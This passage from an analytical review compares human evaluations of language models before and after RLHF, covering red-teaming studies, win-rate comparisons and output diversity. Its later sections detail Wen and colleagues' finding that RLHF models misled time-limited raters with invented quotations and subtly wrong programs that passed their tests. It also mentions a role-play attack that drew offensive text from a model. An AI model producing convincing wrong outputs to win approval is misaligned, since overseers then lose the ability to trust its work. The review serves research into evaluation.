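The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking. In each conversation, which lasted about four turns, the worker saw two replies per turn and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The researchers collected 38,961 attacks, nearly half of them on the largest prompted model, because those attacks also supplied the reward model's training data.

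Ganguli and colleagues measured success by the attackers' ratings and by the reward model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. The two measures led to different conclusions about RLHF.

| Question | Attackers' ratings | Reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompted model harder to attack than the plain one? | No discernible difference | Little difference |
| Is rejection sampling hard to attack? | Yes, the hardest | Yes, though the largest RLHF model is level with it |
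| Are larger RLHF models harder to attack? | No clear trend | Yes |

The study's abstract reports that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow. Only the right-hand column, which shows scores from a reward model, supports this. The RLHF models were trained to maximize that same score, as the researchers acknowledge, so better scores were to be expected, and larger models may simply have been better at earning them.

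The attackers' ratings have problems too. Each person rated their own attack without seeing how another model would reply to it. Someone facing a cautious model could also have tried harder or counted a less harmful reply as a success. Reviewers who later rated a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, although the main results held when the researchers adjusted for unusually prolific or skilled attackers.

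Some harms also require expertise to recognize. A crowdworker who receives instructions for making a bomb or a drug may not know whether they would work, and might record a successful attack when the model has only produced plausible nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers could judge such answers. For example, when attackers asked for personal information, some of the addresses the models supplied appeared to be invented.

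The ratings also covered only harm. The researchers thought the rejection-sampling models did well largely by being evasive, and a model that never answers would do even better. The workers did not find every weakness. Anthropic's own staff could get offensive text from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malicious character, a type of attack missing from the published data.

### SFT against RLHF in *Secrets of RLHF* and Qwen

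The Anthropic studies had no SFT model in the usual sense. Zheng and colleagues did, since they applied RLHF to their own SFT models and then asked annotators to compare the two versions on prompts that they had kept out of training. One pair of models worked in English and another in Chinese. The English results depend heavily on the type of prompt:

| Prompts | RLHF preferred | SFT preferred | Remainder | RLHF win rate, remainder split equally | RLHF win rate, remainder left out |
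|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% | 78.5% | 93% |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% | 57% | 59% |

On harmlessness prompts, which covered subjects such as privacy, politics and prejudice, a third of the comparisons were presumably ties, and these make a large difference to the summary figure. Annotators often saw no difference between the models before and after RLHF, but when they did, they nearly always preferred the one with RLHF.

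The gain in helpfulness was much smaller, and Zheng and colleagues called it slight. A lead of 44% to 30% would fall within the usual margin of error with 100 prompts, but not with 200. With ties split evenly, the win rate is 57%, well below the 73% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT against its SFT model. This gap shows how much the reported effect of RLHF can vary between projects, but it doesn't mean that RLHF itself worked less well here, because the two studies used different models, prompts and annotators.

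The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. Its judgments included more ties than people's did on the harmlessness prompts and showed a larger improvement on the helpfulness prompts. The researchers also compared their models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the only judge. The English model lost 45% of those comparisons before RLHF and 24% after, and the Chinese model's losses fell from 37% to 29%.

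In the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), three annotators ranked several models' answers to each of 300 Chinese instructions on knowledge, writing, coding and mathematics. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the SFT and RLHF versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The RLHF version did better than the SFT version, by what the report calls "significant margins", but worse than GPT-4. The report gives the percentages only as bars in a chart.

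Those bars show each model's wins, ties and losses against GPT-3.5 and don't compare the two Qwen versions directly. Comparing models through a shared opponent can exaggerate or hide the difference between them, as with InstructGPT's smallest model. The annotators ranked all the answers together, so a direct win rate for RLHF over SFT could have been calculated from their rankings, but the chart doesn't include one. The RLHF version was probably better, because the two versions had the same size and pretraining and the reported gap was wide.

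*The Real, the Better* (2024) reports a less clear advantage for RLHF. It compares a method that trains on the behavior of online users with ordinary RLHF and SFT models. All the models with further training received more "excellent" and "good" ratings than the SFT model, by 6 to 18%. But in a count of wins, ties and losses based on the same quality scores, the RLHF and SFT models were statistically equal. Human satisfaction ratings also showed no difference between the two, although GPT-4's judgments did.

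### Who judged Llama 2-Chat

Meta published a chart of Llama 2-Chat's progress through training and a large human evaluation. The two used different judges and different opponents, so the human evaluation is not evidence for the progress shown in the chart, though readers can easily take it that way.

The progress chart follows Llama 2-Chat from its SFT versions through five RLHF versions, comparing each with ChatGPT. Meta's own reward models judged the comparisons in one version of the chart, and GPT-4 judged them in another. By the reward models' scores, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as judge, but the last version still had more than 60% of the wins.

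Meta recognized that its reward models might favor a model trained to maximize their scores. The company checked the scores against human ratings on a seven-point scale and found them well calibrated overall. It also compared them with scores from another reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign of divergence. Even so, the helpfulness reward model predicted people's choices between two answers on Meta's helpfulness data only 63% of the time. Its accuracy was 81% when annotators thought one answer was significantly better and 55% when they saw almost no difference. Average scores over many prompts can still track real progress despite these errors, unless the errors are systematic, and RLHF tends to exploit systematic errors.

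Average scores can also fail to show that a model has become worse at a specific task. The third RLHF version, which took the lead according to the reward models, was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta's researchers noticed this by reading outputs. They traced it to training each version only on the previous version's best answers, and fixed it by training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

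For each of about 4,000 prompts, three raters compared the helpfulness of answers from the finished Llama 2-Chat models and other developers' assistants. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat beat a similarly sized model, MPT-7B-chat, on 60% of prompts. The 70-billion-parameter version won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5%, and lost the remaining 32.5%.

Human raters gave the largest Llama 2-Chat a win rate of about 52% against ChatGPT, with ties split equally. When GPT-4 was the judge, the win rate was more than 60%. The progress chart therefore can't be used to predict human votes, though the gap doesn't prove that GPT-4's ratings were too high, because the two figures come from different sets of prompts and may treat ties differently. Meta also cautioned that the human evaluation had no coding or reasoning prompts, and that raters judged only the last reply in longer conversations.

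Meta had some human judgments of successive versions, because it used both the new model and the previous one to produce answers for the next round of labeling. The progress chart doesn't use these judgments.

A later study, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), again had people compare Llama 2-Chat, now in four sizes, with GPT-3.5. People's ratings generally correlated closely with scores on standard benchmarks. With only four models from one family, though, almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate. All four had been through RLHF, so the result doesn't show whether benchmarks would also predict how people's preferences change from SFT to RLHF.

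In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), human evaluators compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed with GPT-4 nearly as often as with each other. The paper then relied mainly on GPT-4 because human annotation was expensive. This high agreement makes GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for such evaluators, but GPT-4 and the evaluators could still make the same mistakes.

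### GPT-4's win rate over GPT-3.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that labelers preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. The comparison was well designed as a test of two products. The prompts came from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service, and OpenAI removed very short, very common and sensitive ones. Labelers judged which response the user would have wanted. They did not know which model had written each response, and they saw the two in random order.

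It is not a test of RLHF, because both models had been through it. Suppose that $B$ stands for a base model's strength in Elo points and $R$ for what later training added. A win rate of 70.2% corresponds to a lead of 149 points, so

$$149 = (B_{4} - B_{3.5}) + (R_{4} - R_{3.5})$$

If later training had added 200 points to each model, the whole lead would come from the base models. If it had added 200 points to GPT-4 and 51 to GPT-3.5, the base models would have been equal. The win rate would be the same in both cases.

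Other figures make it very unlikely that the two base models were equally capable. Without any RLHF, the GPT-4 base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. On a reading test that needs arithmetic, the scores were 80.9 and 64.1. Better pretraining had therefore produced a more capable model before RLHF began, and some of the labelers' preference presumably came from that. It is impossible to work out how much, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training details, citing competition and safety.

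In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. Multiple-choice scores don't measure human preference, so labelers might still have strongly preferred the RLHF model's answers, as they did with InstructGPT.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes human comparisons of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta withheld the prompts from the teams that built the model so that they could not train for the test. The win rates of Llama 3 and GPT-4 were within the margin of error on nearly all capabilities. These results help someone choose an assistant, but as evidence of RLHF's effect they have the same limitation as GPT-4's win rate, and the models also came from different companies.

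### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blinded test of a model before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, human annotators preferred the trained model on 50.7% of prompts and the starting model on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. These percentages are consistent with 76 wins and 13 losses on 150 prompts, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With a panel of language models as judges, the trained model had more wins (63.3%) but also more losses (13.3%).

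The researchers treat this only as a rough check, because the annotators were not experts. The method also relies on reward specifications for each prompt. These may not have come from people's preferences, so the result may not apply to RLHF as earlier studies practiced it.

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), assessors compared a baseline model with two versions trained on carefully selected data, one with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by DPO. They could also mark both answers as failures.

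| Compared with the baseline | Preferred | Baseline preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| SFT and DPO | 45.8% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 18.8% |

The DPO version beat the baseline slightly less often than the SFT version did, because its comparison produced more ties and more prompts on which neither answer was acceptable. When those cases are left out, both versions beat the baseline 78% of the time. The researchers suspect that DPO caused new failures on some prompts. When assessors compared the two versions directly, the DPO version had a small lead that was not statistically significant. Nearly all the measurable improvement therefore came from SFT, which a comparison with only the baseline would have hidden.

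These papers show that human comparisons of models before and after RLHF are still practical. Finding out whether the companies behind the leading assistants still publish them for their own products would take a review of the model reports and system cards from 2025 and 2026. Such comparisons also need a clear "before" model, which may not exist when post-training mixes several methods over many rounds.

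## Writing with the models: essays, poems and interactive tasks

In most of the comparisons so far, people chose between finished outputs, but three groups of outside researchers measured other things. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested whether people who write with the same model produce similar essays. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared how helpful people found a model to how well they did a task with it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) had people judge poems separately for originality, pleasantness and preference. In each study, a model with further training did worse than a base model on something that an overall win rate would not have shown.

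### Training methods behind OpenAI's model names

Two of the studies used models that OpenAI sold as successors to GPT-3, such as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003. Researchers often called all of them InstructGPT, but OpenAI trained them in different ways. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, and text-davinci-002 only with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly rated model outputs.

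OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME, and its model index also listed text-davinci-001 and text-babbage-001 under it. Labelers had rated the model outputs used in this training 7 out of 7. FeedME is probably the slightly different method that OpenAI mentioned in its InstructGPT announcement.

FeedME uses human ratings only to select examples for the model to imitate. It has no reward model, so it can't produce the over-optimization that OpenAI saw in its 2020 summarization study. It can still pass on labelers' mistakes, because a wrong answer that a labeler rated 7 becomes a training example.

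The model names misled people at the time. An online post attributed some of text-davinci-002's behavior to RLHF, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this claim after it emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

| Study | "Before" model | "After" model | Training of the "after" model | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | davinci (GPT-3) | text-davinci-003 | RLHF with PPO | Instructions said only "the AI" |
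| Interactive tasks | davinci (GPT-3) | text-davinci-001 and text-babbage-001 | FeedME | Surveys said "AI Assistant" or "AI Teammate" |
| Poems | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | SFT, rejection sampling and DPO | Not reported |
| Poems | Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3 70B | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Not reported |

Only the poem study clearly kept the base model the same. OpenAI classed text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5, so different pretraining may explain part of its contrast with davinci in the essay study. Researchers can no longer check this through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI scheduled all four of its models in the table for retirement on January 4, 2024 (*GPT-4 API general availability*).

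### Essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers through Upwork, all native English speakers from the United States with experience in writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words in random order: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. The three essays were on different topics, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. The researchers collected 100 essays for each condition, ten on each of ten topics.

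When writers pressed the Tab key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay, but could reject them all. The paper does not state whether the writers knew which model they were using. Since they used both models in one session, they may have noticed a difference.

Writers used InstructGPT and GPT-3 about equally. They accepted 70% of InstructGPT's suggestions and 71% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT wrote 32% of the characters in the finished essays, and GPT-3 wrote 36%. OpenAI's labelers had strongly preferred InstructGPT, largely because GPT-3 often didn't attempt the request, but in the essay task the model only had to continue a paragraph. Ratings of ten essays from each condition also showed no significant difference in relevance, grammar or depth.

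To measure how alike the essays were, Padmakumar and He compared each essay $d$ with the others on the same topic $t$ and averaged the similarities:

$$\text{hom}(d \mid t) = \frac{1}{|D_t|-1}\sum_{d' \in D_t,\; d' \neq d} \text{sim}(d,d')$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of essays on that topic from one condition. Of the two similarity measures, Rouge-L depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, while BertScore uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context. The researchers applied both to the full essays and to the key points that GPT-3.5 extracted from them, about seven per essay.

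They also measured diversity across all the essays in a condition by grouping similar key points and dividing the number of groups by the total number of key points. They did the same for phrases of up to five words, grouping only exact repeats.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Similarity of full essays (Rouge-L) | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
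| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four thresholds the researchers tried.

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model. GPT-3 did not significantly increase similarity over writing alone. The InstructGPT effect was small, with the similarity of key points 8% higher than without a model. A reader of two essays might not notice it, but it could matter if millions of people write with the same assistant.

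The significance tests for similarity assume that the essays' scores are independent, but each essay also affects the scores of the nine others on its topic, so the tests may overstate the certainty of the result. For distinct key points, the researchers avoided this problem by repeatedly shuffling the essays between conditions to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. InstructGPT's lower diversity was again significant.

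The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the writers' text from the model's. The writers' own phrases and key points were about as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. The extra similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text. Its five suggestions at any one point were also more alike than GPT-3's (average similarity 0.20 versus 0.11), even though both models ran with settings meant to encourage variety.

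A labeler who compares two answers to one prompt can't see this effect. An idea may be the better suggestion every time it appears, but the labeler can't tell that the model offers it to everyone.

### Ratings and performance in interactive tasks

Lee and colleagues recorded 1,015 sessions in which crowdworkers used a model for one of five tasks. The models were OpenAI's davinci, text-davinci-001 and the smaller text-babbage-001, and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo. The two "text" models were trained with FeedME, a form of supervised training on highly rated outputs, so the results show the effects of that training, not of RLHF.

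In one task, 342 people took a multiple-choice quiz and could consult a model on half of the questions. In another, 350 people spent about 30 minutes on a crossword with a model available in a chat window. Each person had access to only one model, so the helpfulness ratings don't come from side-by-side comparisons.

| Measure | text-davinci-001 | text-babbage-001 | davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
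| Quiz: helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Quiz: correct answers with the model | 69% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| Crossword: helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Crossword: correct letters | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |

Users rated text-davinci-001 the most helpful in both the quiz and the crossword, and also did best with it. The other three models ranked differently on helpfulness than on accuracy. In the quiz, users found Jumbo the least helpful but got more answers right with it than with text-babbage-001 or davinci. In the crossword, they rated text-babbage-001 second for helpfulness but got the fewest letters right with it. These reversals are only suggestive, because the differences in accuracy among the three models were not statistically significant.

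The results for individual crosswords are stronger evidence. Users found text-davinci-001 the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it led to significantly more correct letters on only one. On another, its users did significantly worse.

Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident misinformation may have seemed helpful. Crossword users rated text-babbage-001's fluency at 3.14, compared with 2.26 for davinci. When one user asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, text-babbage-001 answered "The United States," but France had won. Crossword users can catch some of these errors because a wrong answer often conflicts with the letters that cross it.

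Davinci's poor performance came partly from how it was prompted. In the quiz and the crossword, the software sent the user's words to the model without adding instructions or examples. One user found that an unfinished sentence such as "cancer is caused by" worked better than a question. In the other three tasks, the software added worked examples to the prompt, and davinci did relatively better.

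One of those tasks was editing news summaries. People changed text-babbage-001's summaries the most, by an average of 16.3 words, compared with 14.2 for davinci and 12.4 for text-davinci-001. A separate group of crowdworkers, who read only the unedited summaries, judged 89% of text-babbage-001's to be consistent with the article, against 57% for davinci and 65% for text-davinci-001. Text-babbage-001 copied much longer passages from the articles than the other models did. Copying had also kept summaries accurate in OpenAI's 2019 study, but here editors found more to change in the copied text.

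In another task, 32 people spent ten-minute sessions writing sentences that expressed a given metaphor. They accepted 71% of davinci's suggestions and 51% of text-davinci-001's, a significant difference. Other crowdworkers rated the sentences written with davinci higher (88% against 78%), while users were slightly more satisfied with what they had written with text-davinci-001, but neither difference was significant.

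The remaining task was conversation about everyday situations. Users thought 94% of text-davinci-001's replies made sense, compared with 89% of davinci's. But they judged 83% of its replies specific to what they had said, compared with 92% of davinci's. They were equally inclined to keep talking to either model.

The researchers illustrated the difference by generating five replies from each model to the message "I have a cat." All five from text-davinci-001 asked for the cat's name. The davinci replies were more varied, although one was "This sentence is false." Because text-davinci-001 was not trained with PPO, its narrow output makes it harder to attribute the similar essays in Padmakumar and He's study to reinforcement learning.

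### Poems judged for originality and pleasantness

West and Potts had Llama 3.1 70B and two models built from it write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. They took five poems from each model on each topic. Crowdworkers from Prolific compared random pairs of poems on the same topic. Some chose the more original poem, some the more pleasant one, and some the one they preferred. These were separate tasks so that one question wouldn't influence another. Each question had 60 comparisons per topic, 720 in all, which West and Potts turned into rankings with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model.

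| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the three models had been equally likely to win, this would have happened about once in 81 tries. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, but this is much weaker evidence of a difference, since under the same assumption it would have happened about one time in five.

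Counting winners also favors a model whose poems vary widely, because only its best poem matters. The base model could have written both the most and the least original poems. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so the rankings are imprecise. The researchers also discarded outputs that weren't four lines long, which removed some of the failures that hurt base models in ordinary use.

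The rankings suggest that people's preferences were related more to pleasantness than to originality. Across the four topics, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The second figure is too close to zero to show that people disliked originality. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, even though one of them won a contest.

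All five poems about sleep by Llama 3.1 Instruct began with "Softly", and four of them with "Softly darkness". One of these was the most preferred poem on the topic and another was the most pleasant. As with the essay suggestions, a rater who sees one such poem may like it, because the similarity is obvious only when the poems are read together.

People did not rate poems from a model with SFT alone, so the contests can't show which stage of training reduced originality. West and Potts compared the stages in a game of hide-and-seek, without human raters. The model chose a hiding place, and a program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. A perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, the Tülu version with only SFT in 53.1%, and the version that also had DPO in 34.9%, so SFT and DPO each made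 the model considerably more predictable in this game. The final reinforcement learning stage made little further difference, with the finished Tülu 3 escaping in 33.2% of rounds.

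## Time-limited raters and wrong answers: the experiment of Wen and colleagues

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed many errors in assertive answers, and Lee and colleagues suspected that fluent misinformation had seemed helpful to users. Neither group compared a model with its earlier version on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues did so with two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered reading questions and one that wrote programs. After RLHF, raters approved the models' outputs more often, including many more of the wrong ones, although the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

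Wen and colleagues call this effect "U-sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. In earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers had told a model to deceive people or had trained it on deliberately flawed data or rewards. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce misleading outputs without such instructions or deliberate flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reported faults in the training setup that may account for much of the result.

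### Two tasks with known answers

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question has four possible answers, and three to five people without a time limit had determined which was right. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. Its output counted as correct if the choice was right, even if the argument was poor.

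The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, so approving a program that failed one rare case was recorded as the same mistake as approving a useless one.

The researchers first used SFT to train Llama 2 7B on 531 human-written answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs. They then trained each model further with PPO and compared it with its SFT version, which isolates the effect of the last stage of training. They released the PPO-trained programming model on Hugging Face under the title *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

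### Three training rewards

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human ratings of answers with arguments, collected in an earlier debate experiment that gave raters no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes on answers to all kinds of requests.

No comparable set of human ratings existed for the programs, so the researchers built an automatic substitute. In a pilot study, their raters mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and running them. So the researchers gave a program the full reward if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that sample programs from the SFT model passed most often.

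This substitute correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as raters did with one another (0.63). Raters' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with true correctness.

The programming setup thus simulates RLHF, without a reward model or human preferences in its training. A program that passes two easy tests and fails all the others earns the same reward as a perfect one. Training gave the model little reason to handle harder cases, so the lack of improvement in correctness isn't surprising. It was harder to predict whether wrong programs would also pass tests that raters wrote themselves, which the model had never seen.

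As in InstructGPT's main evaluation, the judges in the programming test had influenced the training, because the researchers based this reward on their own raters' habits. The two reading models were trained on ratings and votes from people in other projects.

### Raters, time limits and pay

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. After a trial of ten outputs each, they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who accepted whatever argument the model's output contained. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They kept ten, dropping people who were careless or appeared to have used ChatGPT. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than those dropped, so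 the selection may have made the effect look smaller.

Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so the reading raters could only search or skim the passage on screen and had to rely heavily on the evidence the model offered. The programming raters could write test inputs and run the code. The researchers disabled copying so that raters couldn't paste the program into ChatGPT.

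The researchers used 250 questions for each comparison and did not tell raters whether an output came from the SFT or the RLHF model. No rater saw the same question twice, so none could compare the two models' answers. Raters might still have recognized a model's style, but they had little to gain from it because their pay depended on judging correctness.

Raters reported how confident they were that an output was correct: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted 75% and 100% as approval and everything else, including "unsure", as rejection. A correct reading verdict earned $3 and any other verdict $1.50. The programming rates depended on confidence:

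| Rater's verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting uncertainty. Full confidence paid the most in every case. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they acknowledge that the stated confidence should not be read as a true probability.

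### Approval, errors and false positives

The arrows in the table run from the SFT model to the RLHF model.

| | QA, task-specific reward | QA, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Untimed human ratings | Chatbot Arena votes | Two simplest tests |
| Raters and time limit | 35, three minutes | 35, three minutes | 10, ten minutes |
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
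| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the abstract, Wen and colleagues write that the false-positive rate "increases by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS." These are percentage points. Relative to their starting values, the two rates rose by 59% and 62%. The QuALITY figure is for the task-specific reward, and the general reward raised the rate on QuALITY by 23.5 points.

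The raters on the reading task did poorly even before RLHF, with error rates of 41 to 43%, when random guessing between two answers would give 50%. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50%. The scoring may explain part of this, because an "unsure" verdict counted as an error whenever the model was right.

Both reading comparisons started from the same SFT model, but its false-positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The researchers counted false positives only on questions that both the SFT and RLHF models got wrong, so the set of questions depended on the RLHF model. The difference of almost six points also gives some idea of how much these rates vary with the questions and raters.

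The same restriction means the false-positive rates can't simply be combined with the approval figures, which also cover questions that only one model got wrong. Multiplying a model's share of wrong answers by its published false-positive rate therefore wouldn't give the share of its outputs that raters wrongly approved.

The approval and error rates can be combined, because both cover the full range of questions. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $C$ the share of all outputs that are correct and approved, and $W$ the share that are wrong and approved. Then

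$$\text{approval} = C + W, \qquad \text{error} = (a - C) + W$$

Adding the two equations removes $C$, which gives the change in wrongly approved outputs:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error} - \Delta a}{2}$$

If correctness stayed exactly the same, the published figures imply these changes for every 100 outputs:

| Setup | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs approved |
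|---|---|---|
| QA, task-specific reward | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| QA, general reward | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programming | +14.4 | about 0 |

A one-point gain in correctness would lower each figure for wrong outputs by half a point and raise each figure for correct outputs by half a point. So in all three setups, wrong outputs received nearly all of the additional approval, or more than all of it. The drop of 4.8 in the first row is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that RLHF made the reading model's correct answers much more convincing.

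Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. On the reading task, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after RLHF. On the programming task, most of the increase in wrong approvals came at 75% confidence, even though claiming full confidence would have paid better on average. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

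### A wrong argument that raters believed

In one QuALITY story, Parks is an alien living on Earth, and the question is why a doctor could examine him without becoming suspicious. The right answer is that the people of his planet have almost the same anatomy as humans. Both models chose the other answer, that his disguise was too strong, and both invented a quotation to support it.

In the SFT model's version, the doctor calls Parks a fine specimen of a healthy human being and then adds, "You're a human being at all." The rater rejected the answer because the evidence didn't support it. In the RLHF model's version, the doctor pats Parks on the back, tells him he has nothing to worry about, and gives him the same compliment in correct English. The rater approved this answer and wrote that the evidence directly stated how good the disguise was.

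The invented quotation contains no mention of a disguise. If anything, a doctor examining an alien and finding a healthy human body is evidence for the other answer. The rater could have noticed this without looking at the story. The two quotations have almost the same content, and RLHF mainly improved the wording and the scene around it.

Wen and colleagues also found that the SFT model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. The RLHF model kept to its chosen answer more consistently, and its reasoning errors were less obvious. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a rater who checked that a quotation was genuine could still have been misled. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each pattern was.

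### A wrong program that passed five tests

In one APPS problem, people stand in line for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles. Each person has a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program must decide whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change.

The RLHF model's program counts the 25-ruble bills the clerk has received. When someone pays with 100 rubles, the clerk owes 75 in change, but the program subtracts only one 25-ruble bill. If three people pay with 25, 25 and 100 rubles, in that order, the clerk has only 50 rubles to give the last one, but the program prints "YES". The program still passed all five tests a rater wrote, and the rater approved it.

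The SFT model's program gives the same wrong answer for that line of three people. It looks only at the bills of the one or two people just ahead, and accepts a 100-ruble bill if both of them paid with 25. The raters were right to reject this program, but according to Wen and colleagues, they rejected it quickly because it seemed likely to crash when it looked for a person ahead of the first in line. It would not have crashed, because in Python a position just before the start of a list refers to the list's end.

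The raters often began by looking for lines that might cause a crash. This shortcut had helped them reject wrong programs from the SFT model, even when the fault they suspected was not the real one. The RLHF model wrote fewer such lines. A model can become harder to judge because its code shows fewer of the signs raters use to spot bad programs, even if the model gets no better at concealing the actual mistake.

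The wrong RLHF programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short named blocks of code that each do one job) and more branches and loops. On another problem, the SFT model's program put its main check in a small function, where a rater easily found the error. The RLHF model's program had no such function, so the rater relied on tests, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem, while the rejected SFT program passed 58.3%. The convoluted style may be a side effect of training, which rewarded only test results and not readability.

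### Checks on the raters

Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models to test whether a few gullible raters had caused the overall increase in errors.

| Setup | Raters whose error rate rose | p-value, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| QA, task-specific reward | 71% | 0.003 |
| QA, general reward | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 90% | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of an average increase or decrease at least this large if RLHF had no effect on raters' errors. It is small for both reading setups. For programming it is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and slightly different results from one or two programmers could have moved it above that. Nine of the ten programmers did worse, which is somewhat more persuasive evidence, because nine or more would do worse only about 1% of the time if each were equally likely to get better or worse.

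Lower effort does not seem to explain why the programming raters made more mistakes with the RLHF model. They spent slightly longer on its programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The reading raters used the full three minutes with both models, so their times can't show whether they tried less hard with one of them. Both groups worked close to their time limits, and more time might have helped them.

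### Training on true correctness

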